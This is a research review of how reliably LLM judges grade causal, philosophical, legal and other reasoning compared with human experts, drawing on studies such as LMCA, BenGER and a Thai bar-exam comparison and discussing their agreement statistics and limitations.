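Okumura's study concerns causal caution, the tendency to hold back from a causal conclusion when the evidence is insufficient. Four models received six scenarios in which a company's results improved alongside its use of AI, but something else might explain the improvement. The rubric ran from 0 to 3:

| Score | What the response does |
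|---|---|
| 0 | treats the correlation as causal |
| 1 | adds only a vague reservation |
| 2 | names a specific problem such as confounding or reverse causation |
| 3 | also explains what evidence is missing, such as a control group |

Claude Opus 4.7 judged all 480 responses. For each model, 92–100% of responses scored at least 2 when the prompt asked for an academic analysis, but only 7–18% did when it asked for management advice based on the same data.

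To validate the judge, Okumura, an econometrician, graded 50 responses without seeing its scores. The two gave the same score 90% of the time (kappa 0.786) and never differed by more than a point. However, Okumura also wrote the rubric, and all 50 responses were management advice from Claude Opus 4.7, the same model as the judge. Only 11 of the 60 responses from which the sample was drawn scored 2 or more, and ten of those answered the same scenario. The sample therefore probably contained about nine such cautious responses, nearly all to that scenario.

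The rubric is also easy to apply. "There may be confounders" is one of its examples of a response that deserves a 2, so the judge mostly has to notice whether a caveat is present, without deciding whether the proposed confounder is plausible. That may be why agreement was much higher here than in the earlier test of overreaching claims, where judges had to compare the strength of each claim with its evidence.

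Narrow criteria don't guarantee agreement, though. Causal Map's *Evaluating AI-assisted causal coding*, a working paper from July 2026, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check causal links that other models had extracted from interviews and a strategy document. The judge assessed, among other things, whether a quotation supported the link and whether the direction was right. It agreed with a human auditor on whether a link was usable in only 63% of 60 cases and was about 20 points more lenient, though it caught a reversed direction that the auditor had missed. An AI agent carried out the evaluation and drafted the paper, and this was a single small audit, but the result counts against assuming that a judge can reliably apply any yes-or-no causal criterion.

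### Judging whether an explanation is right

Software failures are a useful test of causal grading because the true cause is often known. Porbeck and colleagues had GPT-5 mini explain eight bugs three times each. Twelve people with a software background, mostly computer science graduate students, read a short description of each bug's real cause and marked the 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) did the same.

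The judges' average accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.88 on the causal and practical criteria but only 0.58 on brevity. Accuracy was high on the causal and practical criteria mainly because the participants passed most of the explanations, and a judge that passed everything would have done at least as well on all four. The results are therefore weak evidence for Porbeck and colleagues' claim that judges are a reliable substitute for people on the causal criteria.

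| Criterion | Judges' average accuracy | Accuracy of passing everything | Kappa of the three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 0.74 | 0.78 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Suggests useful next steps | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0 to 0.13 |
| Is brief | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.01 to 0.07 |

The kappas can be calculated from the published accuracies and pass rates. None of the judges graded the causal chain noticeably better than chance. The judges appear weakest on brevity only because the participants failed more of the explanations on that criterion.

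These kappas don't show that the judges are bad at grading causal chains either. The published figures imply that, for each of the 24 explanations, at least half of the participants gave a pass on each of the first three criteria. The sample therefore had no explanation that most participants considered causally wrong, so it could not be used to test whether a judge would notice one.

A second experiment in the same study had more varied explanations. The researchers ranked the explanations by quality, using the judges' scores and two criteria checked by a program, and then had models repair the bugs. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote its explanations from three kinds of debugging information, its repairs passed the previously failing test 89% of the time with explanations in the top quarter and 34% of the time with those in the bottom quarter. Without any explanation, its repairs passed 50% of the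 time. The scores clearly contain some information. But easy bugs are probably both easier to explain and easier to fix, so the difference could again be due to confounding rather than the quality of the explanations.

Professional engineers can disagree a lot about causal explanations, even when they know the answer. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), an AI system proposed three possible causes for each of 12 failures in self-driving heavy vehicles. Two engineers scored the 36 hypotheses against the known fixes. A 5 meant the hypothesis had the right defect and mechanism, and a 4 meant it had the right defect but an incomplete or partly wrong mechanism. One engineer gave at least one hypothesis a 4 or higher in nine of the 12 cases, while the other did so in only four. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.33.

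GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same hypotheses, and their agreement with the engineers (alpha) ranged from 0.33 to 0.63. This was at least as high as the agreement between the engineers, which was itself low. One judge agreed with one engineer on whether the system had solved each of the 12 cases, but agreed with the other engineer on only seven. A study with only one of these engineers as its expert would have reached a very different conclusion about that judge depending on which engineer it used.

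Part of the problem may be that a single score covered both the defect and the mechanism. In *Beyond Thresholds* (2026), five specialists in food microbiology, logistics and food safety graded a model's explanations of why refrigerated goods had deteriorated. They checked separately whether each explanation identified the right event, linked it to shelf life by the right mechanism and recommended an appropriate action. On 40 explanations that all five graded, their kappa was 0.71. The study didn't use a model as a judge, and its cases may have been easier, but it shows that experts can agree well about causal explanations.

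### Judging how to test a causal hypothesis

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) gives the most detailed results, from a benchmark on planning experiments. Ten language models each had to work out which of 20 mechanisms governed a simulated chemical reaction. In each of five rounds, the model chose the starting concentrations of the substrate (the material that reacts), the product and the catalyst. A program then simulated the experiment and reported how well each mechanism fitted all the data so far.

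GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged 1,200 of the models' written responses, giving 0, 1 or 2 on four dimensions:

- Belief update: does the list of plausible mechanisms match the results so far?
- Hypothesis discrimination: does the response identify specific differences between those mechanisms?
- Experiment design: does the proposed experiment directly test one of those differences?
- Predictive reasoning: does the response predict what the experiment would show under each mechanism?

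Two responses to the same problem show how the scale works. Both correctly narrowed down the possibilities and earned full marks on the first two dimensions. The first proposed running the reaction with very little substrate, because one of the mechanisms needs an extra substrate molecule and should slow down or stall, while two others should keep going. It scored 2 on both design and prediction. The second proposed adding product to see whether the reaction would "reset", which had little to do with the difference it had identified, and it didn't say what result to expect under each mechanism. It scored 1 on both.

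One researcher graded 30 responses on all four dimensions. Two colleagues with chemistry expertise then independently graded 60 responses on design and prediction, without seeing the judges' scores. The table gives Spearman correlations, with the two judges' scores averaged.

| Comparison | Belief update | Hypothesis discrimination | Experiment design | Predictive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
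| Researcher and judges, answer level | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Researcher and judges, system level | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Each expert and judges, answer level | – | – | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.59 and 0.72 |
| The two experts, answer level | – | – | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Each expert and judges, system level | – | – | 0.58 and 0.82 | 0.86 and 0.92 |
| The two experts, system level | – | – | 0.60 | 0.94 |

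The correlations for belief update are low because nearly all the responses did well on it, which left little variation to correlate. They are not a sign of bad judging, since the judges' scores were on average only 0.25 points away from the researcher's.

On predictive reasoning, the judges agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. On experiment design, the judges agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. Expert disagreement can't explain this gap, because at the answer level the experts agreed with each other more on design than on prediction. A likelier explanation is that a judge can find predictions in the text, but grading a design requires enough chemistry to work out whether the chosen concentrations would reveal the difference. But the sample is small. The 95% confidence intervals for the answer-level design correlations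 overlap (0.14 to 0.63 and 0.30 to 0.71 for the judges, 0.51 to 0.90 for the experts). The system-level figures rest on ten models with six responses each, and one of the intervals for design runs from −0.12 to 0.88.

The judges' top marks for design were trustworthy. Kuroki and colleagues excluded responses that either judge model had written. Both judges gave a 2 to 21 of the remaining responses, and each expert's average score for those 21 was 1.95. No response received a 0 from both judges, so the study can't show whether the judges would recognise a useless experiment.

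Checking the judges against each other would have been a poor substitute for checking them against experts. On a larger set of 400 responses, the two judges' average design scores for the ten models had a correlation of 0.98. The larger sample explains some of the difference from the expert figures, because it makes the averages less noisy. But two judges can also agree because they share a mistaken idea of what a good experiment looks like.

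Kuroki and colleagues also tested whether better scores went along with better experiments. When they told nine of the models to work through the four steps explicitly, predictive-reasoning scores rose for all nine, but the share of reactions they identified correctly changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The judges saw only the written reasoning, not how informative the experiment turned out to be, so a model could raise its score by spelling out its predictions without choosing a better experiment. Judges agreed with experts less on design than on predictive reasoning, but design scores were, if anything, more closely related to success at the task, with a correlation of 0.92 across the ten models in the main test, compared with 0.74 for predictive reasoning.

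### Is causal reasoning the hardest dimension to grade?

In some studies, causal reasoning is one of the easier qualities for judges to grade. The two engineers in the study of vehicle failures also rated the AI system's timelines for usefulness and freedom from clutter. One engineer's agreement with the two judges (alpha) was 0.41 and 0.63 on whether a hypothesis was correct, 0.34 and 0.35 on usefulness, and −0.14 and −0.51 on clutter. The engineers agreed with each other more on usefulness (0.58) and clutter (0.44) than on correctness, so the judges did worst on the qualities where the engineers agreed more. There were only 12 timelines, but the results suggest that causal reasoning is not always what judges grade worst.

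In medical research, a model's agreement with human reviewers can vary widely among questions that all bear on cause and effect. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* compared the model with human reviewers of randomised trials. On bias from the randomisation process, the model agreed with the reviewers about as well as human reviewers agree with each other. On the overall risk of bias, which combines several such judgments, agreement was lower and clearly below the roughly 80% that the best pairs of human reviewers reach.

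*Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) had models apply a reporting checklist to observational studies in rheumatology. The models agreed completely with the human reviewers on standard formatting. On the item about patients lost to follow-up, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the senior reviewer was −0.25 by AC1, a chance-corrected statistic that works better than kappa when scores are lopsided. Dropouts matter for causal conclusions because the patients who leave a study may differ from those who stay. Grading this item can require understanding the study's methods as well as finding the relevant sentence.

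Written forecasts could provide more evidence, since they often argue about causes and their outcomes eventually become known. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared human and judge scores for 170 forecasts written by models, and more than 94% of the human scores were within one point of the judge's on a five-point scale. However, agreement within one point is a loose standard, and the five dimensions scored include the use of evidence and the treatment of uncertainty but not causal reasoning.

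In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score over 55,000 human forecasts on 60 patterns, including causal reasoning, and tested the scores against what actually happened. On the forecasts that people had also rated for quality, GPT-4o's combined score correlated with accuracy at 0.23, while the human ratings correlated at 0.07. The human ratings depended heavily on length, which had almost no relation to accuracy. The combined score reveals little about causal reasoning in particular, but the comparison shows that a judge can disagree with human graders and predict accuracy better than they do.

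Researchers studying students' science explanations have favoured breaking the reasoning into parts. *Fine-tuning ChatGPT for Automatic Scoring of Written Scientific Explanations in Chinese* (2025) describes a 2017 system that used hand-written rules to find and score the components of an explanation, and its scores correlated strongly with human scores. Some newer methods extract a causal graph from an answer before grading it.

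How well judges grade seems to depend less on whether a criterion is causal than on what the grader has to do to apply it. Judges tend to agree with experts when the rubric names the flaw and the text alone shows whether it is there, as with a known confounder, a stated caveat or an explicit prediction. They do less well when the grader has to work out whether an experiment would succeed or how serious a source of bias is. The evidence is thinnest for weighing a whole causal argument with several possible confounders, a plausible mechanism and incomplete data, which is the task that matters most in policy and business analysis. Most of these studies either split that task into smaller checks or gave the graders the right answer, and the vehicle engineers disagreed widely even when they were given the fix. A good result on a narrow causal criterion therefore doesn't justify trusting a judge's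 overall score for causal reasoning.

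## How well do judges grade philosophical and strategic arguments?

The engineers who graded explanations of vehicle failures knew which repair had worked. Whether humans have free will or whether utilitarianism is true has no comparable answer, and no agreed method for finding one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions conceptual. Strategic questions, such as how to govern advanced AI, are often partly conceptual too, because decisive experiments are rarely possible and people have to rely on argument.

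Without known answers to check conclusions against, Cooper and colleagues grade arguments instead. Suppose someone proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. One critic objects that it gives counterintuitive verdicts in cases like the trolley problem, and another that it struggles when the amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the trolley objection is more central and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the infinity objection hardly matters if the proposal covers only finite cases. Cooper and colleagues admit that their approach is hard to justify theoretically. Their evidence for it is that philosophers have settled few of the big debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important.

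The approach still sometimes requires graders to judge conclusions. If a position rests on the claim that God exists and a critique simply denies it, a grader has to take a side to score the critique.

### What the experts rate

The dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), consists of short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and expert ratings of the critiques. The September 2025 paper describes 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. The version Cooper and colleagues announced in August 2026 has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version, and the researchers deliberately included many that the best judges disagreed on.

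Experts give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how much the position would lose if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | what share of the critique's own claims are true |
| Clarity | how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | how much of the critique contributes nothing (lower is better) |
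| Single issue | whether the critique sticks to one objection |
| Overall | how good the critique is, all things considered |

Strength multiplied by centrality estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose a position says that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would make Z true, so Z is 75% likely. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of 1/3, because refuting X completely would lower the probability of Z by a third, from 75% to 50%. If the critique halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. The expert starts with this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding to get the overall score.

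The rubric scores a critique's correctness and strength separately, while a general impression would blend them. Adding a bad argument to a good critique lowers its correctness but usually not its strength. Noting that most philosophers reject a view does not add strength, and neither does a vague complaint that the position fails to justify its claims.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible:

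1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to two of the critiques, the conclusion follows, but the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought". One critique's reason is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The other's is that premise 2 has to mean, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

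The critique of premise 1 fails because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks Bertie has no duty to marry anyone can accept that she believes otherwise. Three experts gave this critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05, and gave the critique of premise 2 scores between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the critique of premise 1 a 0.9.

Opus 4 matched the experts exactly on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue. It erred only on the two scores that depend on whether the objection works. It gave 0.9 for strength, where the experts gave 0 to 0.1, and 1.0 for correctness, where they gave 0 to 0.2. In its written reasoning, it noted that premise 1 describes a belief, a fact that defeats the objection. It then asserted that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy, without considering whether someone could accept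 the premise and reject the duty.

This was one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical in kind, since the model reached a wrong verdict without much reasoning. Prompts with worked examples led models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors. Checking the critiques' conclusions would not catch this error, because both critiques reach the same conclusion.

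### Why strength and centrality count only as a product

The exact claim a critique targets is rarely stated, so experts who agree about the critique's merits can still rate its strength and centrality differently. For example, someone might object that approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a vital criterion. Two experts might agree that it does fail the criterion, but that the criterion isn't important. One might take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets every vital criterion, and rate the critique central but weak. The other might take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets this particular criterion, and rate the critique strong but peripheral.

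Something similar happened with a real critique in the dataset, which argues that approval voting still forces people to vote strategically. One expert gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Although their component scores differ, the products are nearly the same (0.34 and 0.32), and both experts gave an overall score of 0.35.

Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so often that they stopped trying to resolve disagreements about each score separately and compared judges with experts only on the product of the two. They kept both scores in the rubric because the split helped experts think through their ratings and understand each other's. Reporting agreement on strength alone could make both the experts and the judge look much less reliable than they are.

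### The weighted pairwise ranking error

The 2025 paper ranks judges by how well they order critiques of the same position. For each pair of critiques, the judge's loss depends on the two overall scores that the expert gave:

- If the judge puts the critiques in the same order as the expert, the loss is 0.
- If the judge reverses the order, the loss is the gap between the expert's two scores.
- If the judge gives both critiques the same score, the loss is half that gap.

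The weighted pairwise ranking error averages the loss over the pairs for each position, then averages the results over positions. If the expert's scores are 0.45 and 0.43, reversing their order gives a loss of only 0.02, which is sensible because a gap that small may be noise.

Emery Cooper scored the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 0 and 1. A judge that gave the bad critique 0.9 and the good one 0.8 would have a loss of 1, the largest possible. If it gave the good one 0.95 instead, its loss would be 0, even though 0.9 is far too high for a critique that fails completely. So the ranking error, like pairwise grading, doesn't test absolute scores.

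Random scores had an error of 0.173 across 856 pairs. Random scoring loses half the available points on average, so a judge that reversed every pair would have the maximum error, about 0.35. The last column below gives each judge's error as a share of that maximum.

| Judge | Ranking error | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
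| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| Random scores | 0.173 | 50% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.02 on either side, so the order of the top three is uncertain. But newer and larger models generally did better, and GPT-4o, which researchers have often used as a judge, was only modestly better than chance.

### How well the experts agree

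Cooper and colleagues mostly used another measure to compare judges with people, a weighted average of the gaps between two graders' scores. The overall score normally gets half the weight, and the product of strength and centrality gets a fifth. The table shows how far the ratings of three other experts and GPT-5 were from Emery Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques.

| Expert | Critiques | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
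|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's loss was 28% to 50% larger than the experts'. Some of that difference may come from using the scale differently, which raises the loss but not the ranking error. The effect can be large. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a lower ranking error than Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.118 against 0.143) but a higher loss (0.375 against 0.318). Only a few frontier models had a lower squared error on the overall score than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average, a little over 0.3.

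The researchers also ran a more careful validation on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four experts rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23, all without seeing each other's ratings. They then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings, with instructions to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument itself, not because others disagreed.

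Each expert's ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's differed by 0.169. This comparison favours the experts, since their own ratings make up the average and GPT-5 had no chance to revise after hearing objections. Not all of the experts' improvement came from discussion. Cooper double-checked most of her ratings before the meetings, which alone reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077.

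Most of the large disagreements ended with every pair of experts within 0.3 of each other. Disagreements about correctness were usually easy to resolve, because someone had misjudged what share of the claims were true. Many others came from different readings of the texts or different views of how much detail a refutation needs. The experts largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on its conclusion. The approach depends on this kind of agreement, but this is only one case.

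Three disagreements remained large. In one, the experts continued to find each other's readings of the text implausible.

Another critique addressed the claim that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only interference by other people can reduce it. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. According to the critique, it would be odd to call only the first of them free to walk. The experts disagreed about how convincing this comparison was, and their overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.

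The last one concerned a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The experts disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have considered this, and their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

More discussion might not settle cases like these, because the rubric leaves room for different standards. Another critique in the dataset relies on the view that an act can't be wrong unless it is worse for someone in particular. Many people find that view intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. The experts didn't always agree on how to weigh its intuitive appeal against those objections.

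### Scores in August 2026

The LMCA scores published in 2026 use a different statistic, so they can't be compared with the 2025 ranking errors. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the score is the Pearson correlation between the judge's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Unlike the ranking error, it compares critiques of different positions as well as critiques of the same one. Cooper and colleagues estimate the ceiling at about 85, based on how closely the experts agree with each other.

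The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA, weighted at 60%, with two other benchmarks weighted at 20% each. ACCoRD tests whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for example by checking that it never considers "A and B" more likely than A alone. DTBench is a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. With a ceiling of 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two, the highest realistic index score is about 91.

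On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1). The index measures more than judging. ACCoRD and DTBench together contribute up to 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Cooper and colleagues describe even the best LMCA scores as well below the ceiling. Claude Fable 5 scored lower on the index than Opus 5, though it did better on many other benchmarks. Index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Extending the trend suggests that LMCA scores will start to level off near the ceiling around August 2027, which Cooper and colleagues call a loose estimate.

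### Does more thinking help?

Many models can reason at length before they answer, which is often called extended thinking. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of 2025 models with and without it. The ranking error was lower with extended thinking in six pairs, higher in three and the same in one, and the average improvement was only about 0.001. The error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 but rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4.

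Their best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on maths and coding, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. Another possible reason is that the prompt told every model to think step by step before giving a score, so the models without extended thinking also reasoned in writing. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of extra reasoning, which could be small even if some reasoning is very useful.

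*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* later compared judges' scores with and without written reasoning beforehand. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.065 when it scored immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first, a reduction of 23%. For Qwen 3.6 27B, a much weaker judge, the error fell by only 8%, from 0.108 to 0.100. The evaluation was small, and the averages for Opus covered eight immediate scores but only three reasoned ones, so the exact difference is uncertain. But the improvement fits the Aunt Dahlia example, where a judge stopped reasoning one step too early.

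### One main rater and a recognisable style

LMCA's scores depend heavily on one person. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, and the ranking errors compare judges with her ratings alone. In the 2026 version she rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. Since there are only 2,140 ratings, more than half of the arguments have just one, so their "average" expert score is one person's rating. In the validation, a few colleagues mostly agreed with her after discussion, but they are a small group used to arguing about these topics. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

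Another problem is that a judge could score well by recognising from a critique's style who wrote it. In the 2025 version, model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong. The experts didn't see the source when rating, but they could often guess it, so their scores might also reflect style.

At least one judge overrated weak critiques, especially those written by models. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examined 100 critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Qwen 3.6 gave the model-written critiques an average of 0.72 and the human-written ones 0.62. It gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. It may have been responding to fluent or confident prose. The selection of critiques could also explain part of the difference, because the researchers had picked some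 of the model-written ones after other judges overrated them.

Rewording the critiques hardly changed Qwen's scores, so it wasn't relying on particular phrases. It could still have been rewarding a confident tone, which could remain after rewording. The risk of rewarding style is greater for a judge trained on LMCA, because the judge could learn to give lower scores to anything that reads like a model's work.

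### A second test with debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a dataset with many more human raters. It has 631 opening speeches on 76 debate topics, averaging about 600 words. Fifteen experienced annotators rated each speech on a five-point scale for how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automated systems from around 2021 produced the rest.

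The researchers tested 23 judges. When they replaced one annotator in a pair with a judge, some judges agreed with the other annotator as well as a typical human did, measured by weighted kappa, and Qwen 2.5 72B agreed more. GPT-4.1's ranking of the speeches was closest to the ranking by average human score, with a Kendall's tau of 0.66. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached only 0.53, though it was among the best judges on LMCA. Asking for a one- or two-sentence justification before the score helped most of the larger models slightly. Averaging the 15 strongest judges' scores gave 0.66, the same as GPT-4.1 alone.

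The stronger judges were harsher than the annotators, particularly towards machine-written speeches. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the human debaters' speeches an average of about 4, as the annotators did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the annotators' average for those speeches. One of the GPT-2 speeches argues that a tax on fuel would make fuel cheaper, so a low score isn't obviously a mistake. Judges that overrate weak critiques on LMCA may be about as lenient as those that underrate weak speeches here, because the human scores follow different standards. LMCA's experts ask whether an argument refutes its target, while the annotators here asked whether a speech would work on an audience.

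The debate study is weaker evidence about reasoning in particular, because its single score combines argument strength with relevance, organisation and style. Some of the agreement probably comes from telling rambling text from coherent speech. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and all five judges they used rated these above the expert debaters' speeches, but no people rated the new speeches. The new speeches had clear paragraphs and a summary at the end, while the human speeches were transcripts of recordings, with repeated words and false starts, so the judges may have been rewarding polish more than argument.

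## How well do judges grade reasoning in law, medicine and mathematics?

The annotators of debate speeches and the LMCA experts used standards that researchers had written for the purpose. Lawyers, doctors and maths teachers have graded reasoning for much longer, often with an official marking scheme or a model solution. Such aids give a judge more guidance, but the experts may still disagree with each other.

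### Law

Experts often give the same legal answer very different grades. *SoK* (Nagl, October 2026), a survey of legal grading, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability (ICC) was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people graded each script using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18 where 4 is a pass.

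Nagl and colleagues designed BenGER, their benchmark of German law exams, with this disagreement in mind. German law students learn to apply a rule in four steps: state the rule, define its terms, match the facts to each term and draw the conclusion. In a theft case, a student defines what counts as taking someone's property and then shows which of the suspect's actions fits the definition. Examiners grade the whole written solution, and fluent writing can hide that the student skipped the matching step.

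The researchers checked their judge, GPT-5.4 mini, on three solutions to each of 15 cases: one by an unaided person, one by a person using AI and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution blind, on ten dimensions worth 100 points in total. The judge used the same rubric and also received a reference solution.

The judge's average score differed from the reviewers' by 0.01 points, so it was neither lenient nor harsh overall. On individual solutions, its score differed from the reviewers' mean by an average of 10.8 points. The highest and lowest of the three reviewers' scores were 23.9 points apart on average. If the reviewers' errors follow a bell curve, a fourth reviewer would miss the average of the other three by about 13 points, so the judge did at least as well as a typical reviewer. The judge's kappa with the reviewers on whether a solution should pass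 was 0.60.

The judge's scores correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.64 on those written by models. A single reviewer had an ICC of 0.63. By the ceiling calculation described earlier, a perfect judge would reach a correlation of about 0.9, and a judge as noisy as one reviewer would reach about 0.73.

Nagl and colleagues also ran the alternative annotator test. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each passed by winning against three of the five reviewers, while four other judges failed. When the researchers used the case author's grade as the standard, GPT-5.4 mini again won against three reviewers on human-written solutions but against none on model-written ones.

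Both the pass and the failure are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of reviewers that GPT-5.4 mini could replace ran from 15% to 95%. Each reviewer had graded an average of 18 human-written solutions and 9 model-written ones, while the recommended number is 50 to 100. The smaller sample of model-written solutions would by itself have made it harder for a judge to pass the test on them. But all six judges also did worse on the model-written solutions, and the correlation fell too.

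The judge's agreement with the reviewers was highest on dimensions such as reaching the correct result and identifying the legal issues, and lowest on terminology and formal correctness. It also tended to disagree with them when a solution reached its result by a different route from the reference solution, which is a serious problem in law, where several routes can be defensible.

### One omission, three verdicts

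Average agreement can hide a sharp split over a few answers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded 15 answers to questions written for a mock Thai bar exam. They all received the official grading regulation and a reference answer. The regulation sets a range of points for each combination of final answer and reasoning quality. A correct answer earns 0 or 1 out of 10 if its reasoning is "unusable", 5 to 6 if it is "acceptable" and 7 to 8 if it is "good".

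One question was about when a director's actions bind a company. Three candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule, leaving out the exception for people who deal with the company in good faith, which decides the case. The regulation doesn't set the size of the deduction for this omission.

One examiner called the reasoning in one of these answers unusable and gave it a 1, while the other two called it good and gave it a 7 and an 8. The three judges that the researchers studied most closely (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) called it acceptable and gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5 respectively. All six graders noticed the missing exception but disagreed about how much it mattered.

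Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among those three judges. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the judges. So the examiners were about as consistent as the judges except on one point that the regulation left open.

On the disputed answers, 22 of the 26 judges averaged at least 5, close to the scores of the two more generous examiners. Three judges fell in between, and one averaged 2.33. None consistently gave the strict examiner's 1s and 2s. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that judges reproduce the majority view and miss the minority one. For the three main judges, "compromise" may be a better description, because seven of their nine scores were in the "acceptable" range, between the strict examiner and the other two. It is also unclear how general the pattern is, since it rests on three answers and one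 dissenting examiner.

The study shows that researchers who pick the judge that agrees best with the experts' average risk rejecting judges that share the strict examiner's reading, even if that reading is legally defensible.

### When the experts barely agree

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court reasons through such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students rated 60 of the model's analyses, covering 22 cases, on how fully they treated each step compared with the Court's judgment. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did the same.

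On this dimension, alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. Rank correlation with the students' average was 0.16 for Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because their grades follow a pattern the models share rather than human judgment.

The figures are too weak to support that conclusion. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's grades, the average of three students' grades has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. A fourth student would correlate with it at about 0.14, which is lower than any of the judges' correlations. The students' disagreement could therefore explain most of the low correlations, although this calculation is rough, partly because alpha also falls when graders differ in strictness.

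Raina and colleagues argue that the low alpha is misleading because the students' scores clustered near the top of the scale and 87% were within a point of each other. But this clustering also lowers the correlations with the judges. The ratings vary too little to show whether a judge can tell a thorough analysis from a shallow one.

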